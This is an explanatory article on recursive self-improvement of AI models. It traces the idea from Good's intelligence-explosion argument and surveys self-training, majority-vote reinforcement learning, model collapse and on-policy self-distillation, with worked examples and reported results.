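# Recursive self-improvement of AI models: self-distillation, model merging and the pace of progress

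## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a better successor, which is then better at producing the next one. The successor may be a retrained version of the same model or a new model built with the old one's help. The idea was purely speculative for decades, but it is now relevant to ordinary engineering because language models write some of the text that later models train on, much of the code at the companies that build them, and a growing share of the experiments those companies run. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how strictly one defines "recursive", and people who use the term disagree.

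### From Good's argument to the companies' usage

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

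Good's premises establish only the first step, in which one machine designs a better one. An intelligence explosion requires that step to repeat, and each new machine must be enough of an improvement to produce the next, which may be harder to design. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Chalmers's argument assumes this thesis without proving it.

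The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and gave it a narrower meaning. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that recursion happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". For example, a programmer might ask an AI to improve the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve its memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but if the AI succeeds, it can adopt the new algorithm and become a better programmer for the next task. Yudkowsky did not count human history as an example, because farming and science gave humanity more inventors and better methods but left the human brain much the same.

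AI companies mostly no longer use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a program that edits itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI uses the term more loosely, for AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of quotations from Good onwards, records both a strict and a loose sense from Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His "maximalist" version is the autonomous one, and in his "prosaic" version the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026)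 probably uses the term most broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

These definitions combine the question of how much of the work the AI does with the separate question of whether each improvement helps with the next. Gains could shrink each time even if a company handed all the work to a model, or grow each time with people and models working together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the second question as the defining one. Improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement, and the cycle may run through people, AI agents and automated tests together. On that view, AI doing a rising share of the work inside a company is not by itself evidence of recursion.

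### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. To produce a sentence, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

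The weights start random. In pretraining, engineers run the network over a large body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. It is about 0.1 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave only 0.01. An algorithm works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the penalty, adjusts them all, and moves on to the next batch of text. From time to time the engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume a failed run or compare the model at different stages of training.

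A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training shapes how it reasons and responds. Part of this is further imitation, using examples of good answers, and part is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The update makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the other six less probable. The verifier, which scores the attempts, may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model or a majority vote among the attempts. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers with much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, but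 doubts that such progress carries over to everything else that building a better model requires.

A model can also learn from another model through distillation, which adjusts a student model's weights to match a teacher model's outputs. The teacher provides a probability for every token at each position, while ordinary text provides only the one correct token, so the student gets far more information from the same sentence. When the teacher and student are the same model, or two versions of it, this is called self-distillation.

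The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, with each token weighted by the teacher's probability. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when the student gives almost no probability to a token to which the teacher gives a high probability. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. Swapping the two roles gives about 0.092, so a developer has to choose which direction to use.

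### The loop that every method shares

Methods of self-improvement differ a great deal in their machinery, but all of them go through the same four steps:

1. The system produces candidates, such as answers, altered weights, edited programs or research ideas.
2. A verifier judges the candidates.
3. The gain goes into the successor, for instance by training on the winning answers or by keeping the better program.
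4. The successor starts again from the first step.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) divides the process into slightly finer steps, treating task setting as a separate step, and grades systems by how much of the loop they run without outside intervention.

A weakness at any step can stop the whole process. If the candidates are all alike, the verifier cannot pick a better one. Salvaggio compares a closed loop without fresh input to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the third step is missing, the gain does not last. A model that drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it may well give a better answer, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

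The second step causes the most trouble. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the bottleneck in every branch of the field is the reliability of whatever defines "better". Training on self-generated data works where answers can be checked and degrades elsewhere. Demonstrated results are stronger where the verifier is stronger, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom.

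Chen and colleagues also distinguish improvement against a fixed, external verifier, which tends to converge, from open-ended improvement, where the system also rewrites its own criteria. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of the first kind. Such a loop can be very useful, but it can improve the system only as far as the verifier can distinguish better from worse.

### One gain, steady gains and compounding gains

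The gains from repeated rounds of self-improvement can add up in different ways. Suppose a model has a capability of 100 on some scale, and every round uses the same amount of computing power and human effort. If the first round adds 10 points, later rounds could add more, fewer or the same number.

| Rounds completed | Gain happens once | Same gain every round | Each gain enlarges the next |
|---|---|---|---|
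| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 110 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 110 | 200 | 259 |
| 30 | 110 | 400 | 1,745 |

In the last column, each system adds a tenth of its own level, so the first round adds 10 points and the thirtieth adds 159. Only this column is recursive in the strong sense. It is hard to recognise early on because after two rounds it is only one point ahead of steady progress, a gap smaller than the noise in most measurements of AI capability.

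The standard example of a one-time gain is the optimising compiler, a program that translates programs into faster machine code. Running it on its own source code produces a faster compiler. But the new compiler has the same optimisations as the old one, so a second pass gains little. Yampolskiy illustrates the pattern with a gain of perhaps 20% from the first pass, 3% from the second, and nothing after a few more.

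Yudkowsky explained the difference with bonds. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If they spend the interest, their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If they reinvest it, the money they have already accumulated helps determine how fast more arrives. If y is the total so far, spending the interest makes y grow at a constant rate, dy/dt = a, while reinvesting it makes y grow exponentially, dy/dt = a·y.

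This suggests testing a process by imagining a one-time boost and asking whether later growth speeds up. Yudkowsky tried this on the chip industry, where engineers use computers to design computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had sealed machines from ten years in the future, the doubling time of chip performance would shrink from eighteen months to about seventeen, which suggests a feedback loop, but a weak one. The same thought experiment for AI asks how much sooner a company would produce the model after next if it received its next model a generation early.

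The economist Robin Hanson objected that the test has no clear line between small and large effects, except in very simple models, and that growth factors can reinforce one another without any acceleration. The objection seems right for real cases. Yudkowsky had already granted that a loop can be sustained yet extremely weak, so the test is better read as measuring how recursive a system is than as sorting systems into two categories.

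*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion that experimenters can apply. The successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue from each system to the next. Progress can therefore accelerate without recursive self-improvement, as when a company doubles its staff and computers and releases better models faster even though each improvement takes more work than the last. Yampolskiy similarly excludes a system that only acquires more memory of the kind it already has, which makes it run better without making it better at improving itself.

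Published productivity figures do not answer the question either. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this number overstates the real gain, and such a speed-up is compatible with any column of the table. The research literature is somewhat more informative. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from September, found that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but that reliable acceleration had not yet been established.

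Forecasts differ over which column to expect. Yudkowsky thought the steady middle course very unlikely. Once a system's improvements feed back into the system, he argued, progress should either stall or run away, because anything in between needs diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects something close to that middle course. Lambert says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model yields bigger improvements than the one before and no friction builds up. He expects models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction to break those assumptions, so that the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

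### The routes from a model to its successor

A model can improve its successor through its outputs, its weights, its code or its research work. Outputs become training data when a verifier selects good answers for the successor to train on, or when one version of a model teaches another. Model merging uses weights more directly: developers combine the weights of several models by arithmetic, with little or no further training.

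The code is mostly the software around the model, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control program that make it an agent able to act over many steps. A model that can program can rewrite this software and, in principle, the scripts that train it. Research work covers the rest of what an AI developer's staff do, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting the results. This work affects the successor through whichever methods the developers adopt.

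Research has the widest effect of the four routes, because a better training method changes how every later model is trained, and a discovery about data or merging also improves the other routes. It is also the hardest to judge. A verifier can score an answer once someone has posed the question, but Chen and colleagues point out that someone must first choose what is worth evaluating.

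## Training a model on its own checked answers

The simplest way to turn a model's outputs into a better model is to collect its answers to many questions, throw out those that fail a check, and train the model on the rest. This is filtered self-training, which fills in the general four-step loop as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to every question in a training set, usually with its working.
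2. A verifier accepts or rejects each one, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running a program against tests.
3. Engineers fine-tune the model on the accepted answers, with the same next-token training as in pretraining.
4. The retrained model answers the questions again, and the next round begins.

### STaR and ReST-EM

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method's best-known early form, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". The researchers started with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each question came with the correct option but no explanation. Given ten worked examples, GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for every question and chose an option. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the correct option and fine-tuned on it. They repeated this process, fine-tuning the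 original GPT-J each time so that the model would not overfit, meaning learn the quirks of its training examples.

This loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because failed questions add nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed GPT-J the correct option for each question it had failed, asked it for reasoning that led to that option, and deleted the hint before training. Accuracy on held-out questions was 36.6% with the worked examples alone, 68.8% after self-training without hints, and 72.5% after self-training with hints. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

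The verifier checked only the final answer, not the reasoning. With five options, a guess passes a fifth of the time, and the reasoning before it enters the training set even if it is bad. Sampling more varied answers made the results worse, because more bad reasoning reached the right option by luck. The starting model also has to be good enough to succeed sometimes, and the older GPT-2 could not start improving even on addition.

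In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues tried a similar method, ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They drew 32 answers to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. They kept at most ten correct answers per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. In mathematics, accuracy on new problems rose by about six points, mostly in the first round. The larger model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. In programming, the second round made the model worse on new problems even as its score on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting.

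Repeating the process helped somewhat, beyond supplying more samples. When Singh and colleagues ran a single round with three times as many samples, the model reached only 40.3%. The model's own solutions were also better training material than human ones, even when the comparison used one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so questions. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the model's solutions are closer to the text it already tends to produce.

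### What the check contributes

A model that trains on its own text gets no new facts from it, so any gain has to come from selecting which answers to train on. This can help because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them is quick.

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right and 270 of those pass, while 140 of the 700 wrong ones also pass. The filtered set therefore has 410 answers, of which 66% are right. A successor that matched this set perfectly would go from 30% to 66% in one round. Other checkers would give the same model quite different training sets:

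| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Good | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Weak | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Misleading | 40% | 60% | 22% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the checker's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its rate for wrong ones, which is 4.5 for the good checker. A stricter checker that accepted 9% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones would produce a set with the same proportion of right answers, but with a tenth of the data.

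Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this gain the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap*. Let f(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let w(x, y) be the weight the checker assigns to that answer, 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. The filtered distribution is proportional to f(y|x) · w(x, y). The gap is the average score of answers drawn from the filtered distribution minus the average score of the model's ordinary answers, which is 36 points in the example. A round of training improves the model by at least the gap minus any loss from the successor's imperfect imitation of the filtered set.

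Song and colleagues had each model answer every question 128 times and judge its own answers, then measured the gap. The smallest models had no gap on mathematics problems, even though some of their answers were right. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computing power used in pretraining, at least for some ways of asking the model to judge. Most models had no gap on questions that only test factual recall, presumably because a model must know a fact to judge it.

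### Sharpening

When a model checks its own answers, it is not obvious why training on them should help. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information that the model did not already contain. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that it instead makes existing information easier to reach. A model can quickly compute the probability it assigns to a given response, but finding its most probable response can be extremely slow. Self-training does some of this search in advance and stores the result in the weights. Huang and colleagues call this "sharpening" because probability moves towards responses that the model already rates highly.

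In the simplest version, the sharpened probability of a response is proportional to π(y|x) · exp(r/β), where π(y|x) is the original probability, r is the model's rating of the response, and β controls how far the new model may move from the old one. If the rating is the logarithm of π(y|x) and β is 1, sharpening squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each. Sharpening raises the right answer to 56%. But if one wrong answer has 40%, the right one 30% and three other wrong answers 10% each, sharpening raises the leading wrong answer to 57%, and further rounds will drive the right answer's probability toward zero.

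Huang and colleagues found that drawing 50 responses from a model and keeping the one it gave the highest probability often beat the usual method of taking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning the model on the selected responses built some of that benefit into its weights. Their theory requires the original model to give good responses a reasonable probability, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can in principle relax this condition.

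If self-training only sharpens abilities a model already has, it should help little on problems that the original model almost never solves. Xu, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Phantom Gains* (2026) with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They ran three rounds of training on 256 problems each and varied only the source of the accepted solutions. On 22 of 60 competition problems, the original model succeeded in at most five of 1,408 attempts. Self-training improved results on zero to two of these 22, while training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on eight to eleven. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

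Xu and colleagues also showed that such experiments can easily mislead. They tested the same untrained model twice and counted a problem as "learned" if the model had failed it 128 times in the first test but solved it at least once in the second. By this common measure, the model learned 7 of 25 problems without any training.

The evidence for sharpening is good but comes mostly from short runs. Xu and colleagues used one model, trained only a small set of added weights, and say their result does not rule out new abilities from longer training. Singh and colleagues' results fit the theory slightly less well, because after ReST-EM the model was more likely to find a right answer at every number of attempts they tried, though the gain was usually largest for a single attempt.

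### Majority voting in place of an answer key

Most questions do not come with an answer key, so a common substitute is to draw many answers from the model and treat the most frequent one as correct. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, giving 1 to an answer that matches the majority and 0 to any other. They report that the trained model can beat the majority vote of the model it started from and comes close to a model trained with the true answers. This can work because, even when the majority is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly receives 0, and because the vote becomes more accurate as the model improves.

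Voting fails in the same way as sharpening. When the most popular answer is wrong, as in the example, drawing more votes only makes the wrong result more certain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards the popular error, which increases its share of the vote, so the next round rewards it more often. Checking answers with an outside tool can break this cycle.

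Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this shared bias from the random error that comes from counting too few votes. Their method makes smaller updates where the vote looks unstable, and it matched or beat the best existing vote-based method in 24 of 30 settings. The method reduces only the random error, because the bias generally can't be detected without outside information. Results also vary with the random seed. When Xu and colleagues ran the same vote-based training with three different seeds, accuracy on the competition problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

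### Models that write their own questions

All these methods need someone to supply the questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one model to both write the tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs every proposed program in Python, rejects those that crash or give different outputs on two runs, and later uses Python to check the solutions.

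The model also receives a reward for writing useful tasks. The system estimates the share s of attempts that solve a new task and sets the reward to 1 − s, or to zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight gets 0.125. This favours the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve.

Starting from a single trivial program, a coding model with seven billion weights raised its average score on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4. It beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, even though its rivals had trained on thousands of problems chosen by people. Versions with three and fourteen billion weights gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. The "zero" in the method's name, Absolute Zero, refers to the lack of human-chosen training tasks. The model had already gone through ordinary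 pretraining, and the Python interpreter supplied a correct verdict on every answer.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) removed the interpreter as well. Starting from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. The system discards the question unless the model reaches the same answer in a fresh conversation and again after rewording the question. A second filter drops questions that the model being trained already gets right every time. Training uses self-distillation, in which the model learns token by token from a copy of itself that can see the generated solution.

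They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 47.7%, while fine-tuning directly on the same generated answers gave only 38.3%. Training on unfiltered questions reached 42.7%, so the filters accounted for about half the gain. With written reasoning, accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 71.1%. This looks like sharpening, because the original model could already work out many of the answers that it later learned to give without written reasoning. The gain with written reasoning was larger on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 72.7% to 80.9%.

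The method also tolerates bad data surprisingly well. When Sick and colleagues replaced three quarters of the generated answers with wrong ones in a test without filters, performance fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 for direct fine-tuning. But the filters check whether the model's answers agree with each other, so they miss errors it makes consistently. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

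### How results follow the strength of the verifier

These experiments fit on the scale of verifiers from the survey by Chen and colleagues. Proof checkers rank first because they never accept a false proof. Running code against tests ranks second because it is reliable but can miss errors the tests do not cover. Learned judges, such as a second model that grades answers, rank third because their reliability depends on how competent they are. Majority voting belongs at the bottom because it measures only the model's agreement with itself.

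Chen and colleagues call the link between verifier and results a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law", and it does not determine the result of any one experiment. For example, Sick and colleagues got sizeable gains from self-agreement alone. Choosing a verifier also involves a trade-off, because proof checkers cover only a narrow range of tasks while a model can give an opinion on anything.

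In one experiment in the survey, researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside verification step in the third round was enough for the models to start making substantive changes again.

### Where repeated rounds stop

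Repeated filtering would soon produce a nearly perfect model if the checker's errors were random. In the example with the good checker, a second round would raise the share of right answers from 66% to 90%. But a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer has already approved everything in the filtered set, so a second round removes nothing and the share stays at 66%. Real checkers fall somewhere in between. Song and colleagues found that when models judged their own answers, the gap shrank to nothing within a few rounds, and it did not last longer for larger models.

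Errors that pass the check can also compound. In *Recursive Improvement*, a blog post about a 2025 experiment, Kellogg describes a model that trained on its own solutions to increasingly long multiplications. Without a filter, its accuracy held for several rounds but collapsed by the tenth, which the researchers called an "error avalanche". Taking a majority vote on each answer kept errors low enough for the model to keep improving. This works best for problems that have clear answers and can get harder in small steps.

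Training on accepted answers also reduces variety, because it makes those answers more probable and all others less so. Song and colleagues found that the effective variety of answers fell from round to round. Models that write their own questions can similarly settle on a narrow range of tasks that reliably earn the reward.

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some problems. Xu and colleagues followed 1,163 problems near the limit of their model's ability. Training on answers that matched the answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems that it had previously solved more often than not. It lost 88 when trained on majority-vote answers, while random variation in an untrained model accounted for about 8. When they used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning on the same training problems, all three runs ended in endless repetition.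 In one run, the vote gave no warning of this, becoming more accurate and more unanimous just before the end.

Training can be unstable even with a good verifier. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a coding model trained on real test results improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to almost zero. Sick and colleagues' model was more stable, peaking at 47.7% after seven rounds and staying at 46.2% from the twelfth to the twentieth, but they cannot yet identify the best stopping point without labelled answers.

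### Model collapse and the role of real data

Model collapse is a failure caused by training on a model's raw outputs instead of human text. In Shumailov and colleagues' original experiments, published in *Nature*, each model in a series learned from the previous model's outputs. Rare content disappeared first, and later models degenerated. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that this happens because generated text tends to leave out rare material. If an expression appears in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the expression cannot pass it on to the next model.

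Model collapse can take a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculated its speed for simple statistical models and found that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. For a bell curve re-estimated from n samples each round, the spread shrinks to zero after about n rounds.

The main reply is that developers have no reason to throw the real data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models tend towards collapse when each generation's outputs replace the original data, but found no collapse across a range of model sizes and designs when the outputs accumulated alongside it. Later work also found that errors stay below a fixed limit when data accumulates, instead of growing from one generation to the next.

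This makes collapse avoidable, but whether generated text improves a model still depends on the check. STaR and ReST-EM have a further safeguard, because they restart from the original weights in every round and so never move far from a model trained on human text.

Chen and colleagues note that nobody has established how much real data or outside checking is enough. They cite a theoretical argument by Zenil that a system must degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. That seems hard to reconcile with the accumulation result, where the share of real data also keeps shrinking while the amount stays the same. They conclude that fully closed loops do degrade, but that no practical system has to be fully closed.

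## On-policy self-distillation, step by step

Filtered self-training uses a check only to accept or reject whole answers, whereas self-distillation gives the student feedback on every token. But when the teacher and student are the same model, it is not obvious what the student could learn. Image recognition provided early evidence that it can learn something.

### Born-again networks

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled images, then trained a second network of the same design from new random weights. The second network learned to predict the correct labels and to match the first network's probabilities. These "born-again" networks made fewer errors than the networks they learned from, and the method also worked for language modelling. The researchers could repeat it for several generations, but the gains shrank and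 eventually levelled off.

The usual explanation is regularisation, or discouraging overfitting. A picture labelled "cat" is treated as 100% cat, even if the picture is blurred or the label is wrong. A trained teacher might give 80% to cat, 15% to fox and 5% to dog. A student that matches these softer targets is less likely to memorise odd examples, and it also learns which animals look alike. Furlanello and colleagues separated the teacher's confidence in its top choice from its probabilities for the other categories, and found that both affect the student. If regularisation is the main cause, the gains must eventually stop, because the amount of memorising to prevent is limited and too much smoothing would erase real distinctions.

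The self-distillation methods of 2026 give the teacher privileged information that the student does not get, such as a worked solution or an error message. The teacher of a born-again network, by comparison, is trained only on the original training data.

### One step of training

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, illustrate the method with a small programming task. One training step goes as follows:

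1. The student gets a question and writes an answer. Here the question asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that uses "range(1, n + 1)".
2. The same model, now acting as the teacher, gets the question together with the privileged information. In this case it is a piece of feedback: "Don't include n."
3. The program runs the student's answer through the teacher, which computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. The teacher does not write an answer of its own.
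4. An update to the weights moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

The student's input never includes the feedback, so the update trains the model to act as if it had received the feedback. The method is on-policy because it trains on text that the student has just produced. The teacher adds little computing time because it can process all the tokens of the student's answer at once, while the student has to write them one at a time.

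The teacher's prompt has to discourage copying. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) show the teacher a reference solution and then ask it to solve the problem using its own approach. Otherwise, the teacher might favour only the exact wording of the reference, which would be a poor guide for an answer that solves the problem differently.

### The loss and one worked token

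The loss adds up the mismatch between student and teacher over all the tokens of the answer. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, state it compactly. Let sₜ be the question plus the part of the student's answer before token t, let c be the privileged information, and let π be the model's probabilities for the next token. The loss is then

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, c) )

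Both terms use the same model and differ only in whether the input includes c. This is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each possible token by the student's probability. At one position, it is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's.

Suppose that after "range(1, n" the student gives a probability of 0.7 to a plus sign and 0.3 to a closing bracket. The teacher, which has the feedback, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The reverse KL divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8), or 0.877 − 0.294, which is about 0.58. The update makes the plus sign less likely and the bracket more likely. If it moves the student to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.38. Earlier in the answer, where the feedback makes no difference to the probabilities, the divergence is close to zero, so the update changes almost nothing.

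The update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by moving the teacher towards the student, which would teach the model to ignore the feedback.

### One score per answer or one per token

Reinforcement learning gives much less detailed feedback. The usual baseline in these papers is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model try each question several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest version, every token of a right answer gets a credit of +0.75 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25, including the many that were fine.

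In self-distillation, the credit for a token is ln(q/p), which in the worked example is −1.25 for the plus sign and +0.98 for the bracket. The student learns which token was the problem and what to write in its place. It can learn even when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO gives every token zero credit in that case. When Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO, within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no differences in score to learn from.

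*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this in terms of information. A model learns a roughly fixed number of bits from each reinforcement learning attempt, however long the answer is, while the amount it learns from distillation grows with the number of tokens. The article compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and being told only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each move.

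It also gives an example in which a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The larger teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the misguided lines of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding tokens.

In token-level feedback, the credit for each token is only the teacher's estimate, so it can be biased, whereas a correctness score comes from an answer key or a set of tests. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased in this sense, and they accept some bias in return for less noise.

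### What the denser feedback saves

The best-known cost figures are from Thinking Machines, which used a separate model as the teacher. Its main experiment started with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base after fine-tuning on 400,000 worked solutions. The model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The article compares costs in three ways:

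| What distillation replaces | Reported saving in computing | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on about 2 million solutions | 9 to 30 times | The company estimated the cost of the longer fine-tuning run by extending a trend |
| Reinforcement learning in Alibaba's own work | About 10 times | 1,800 GPU hours for a score of 74.4%, against 17,920 for 67.6% |
| Repeating a reinforcement learning run | 50 to 100 times | The teacher was a model that had already completed the run |

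The largest saving is the easiest to misread because it was possible only after a full reinforcement learning run. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the model it had started from. The distillation took seven to ten times fewer steps than the reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to search for a good strategy, and that distillation is a shortcut for learning a strategy that has already been found. Distillation can therefore pass a gain to a successor with little compute, but another method has to produce the gain first.

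An earlier checkpoint of a model can also serve as its teacher. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and ordinary chat, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

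Plain fine-tuning on a model's own answers did not preserve its behaviour in the same way. When the company trained Qwen3-32B on unfiltered samples of text it had generated, the model became worse at following instructions. This may be because every finite batch differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update changes the model a little, and it then trains on text it would no longer write.

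### Demonstrations, error messages and worked solutions

Three papers from January 2026 replaced the separate teacher with the model itself. They use nearly the same algorithm but give the teacher different information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses expert demonstrations. The other two papers are by Hübotter and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues.

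| Paper | What the teacher gets | Teacher's weights | Divergence used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | An expert's answer to the same question | A running average of the student's | Forward KL |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages, failed tests or a correct attempt by the same model | A running average of the student's, or a blend with the starting weights | Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric mix of both directions |
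| Zhao and colleagues | A worked solution from a dataset | Frozen at the start | Forward KL, with a cap on each possible token's contribution |

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a model to learn new skills without losing old ones. They first tested whether a model makes a good teacher when it is given a demonstration. On tasks that require choosing the right call to a software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% alone and 100% with a demonstration. They read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's probabilities also stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. A smaller shift should disturb fewer of the model's other abilities.

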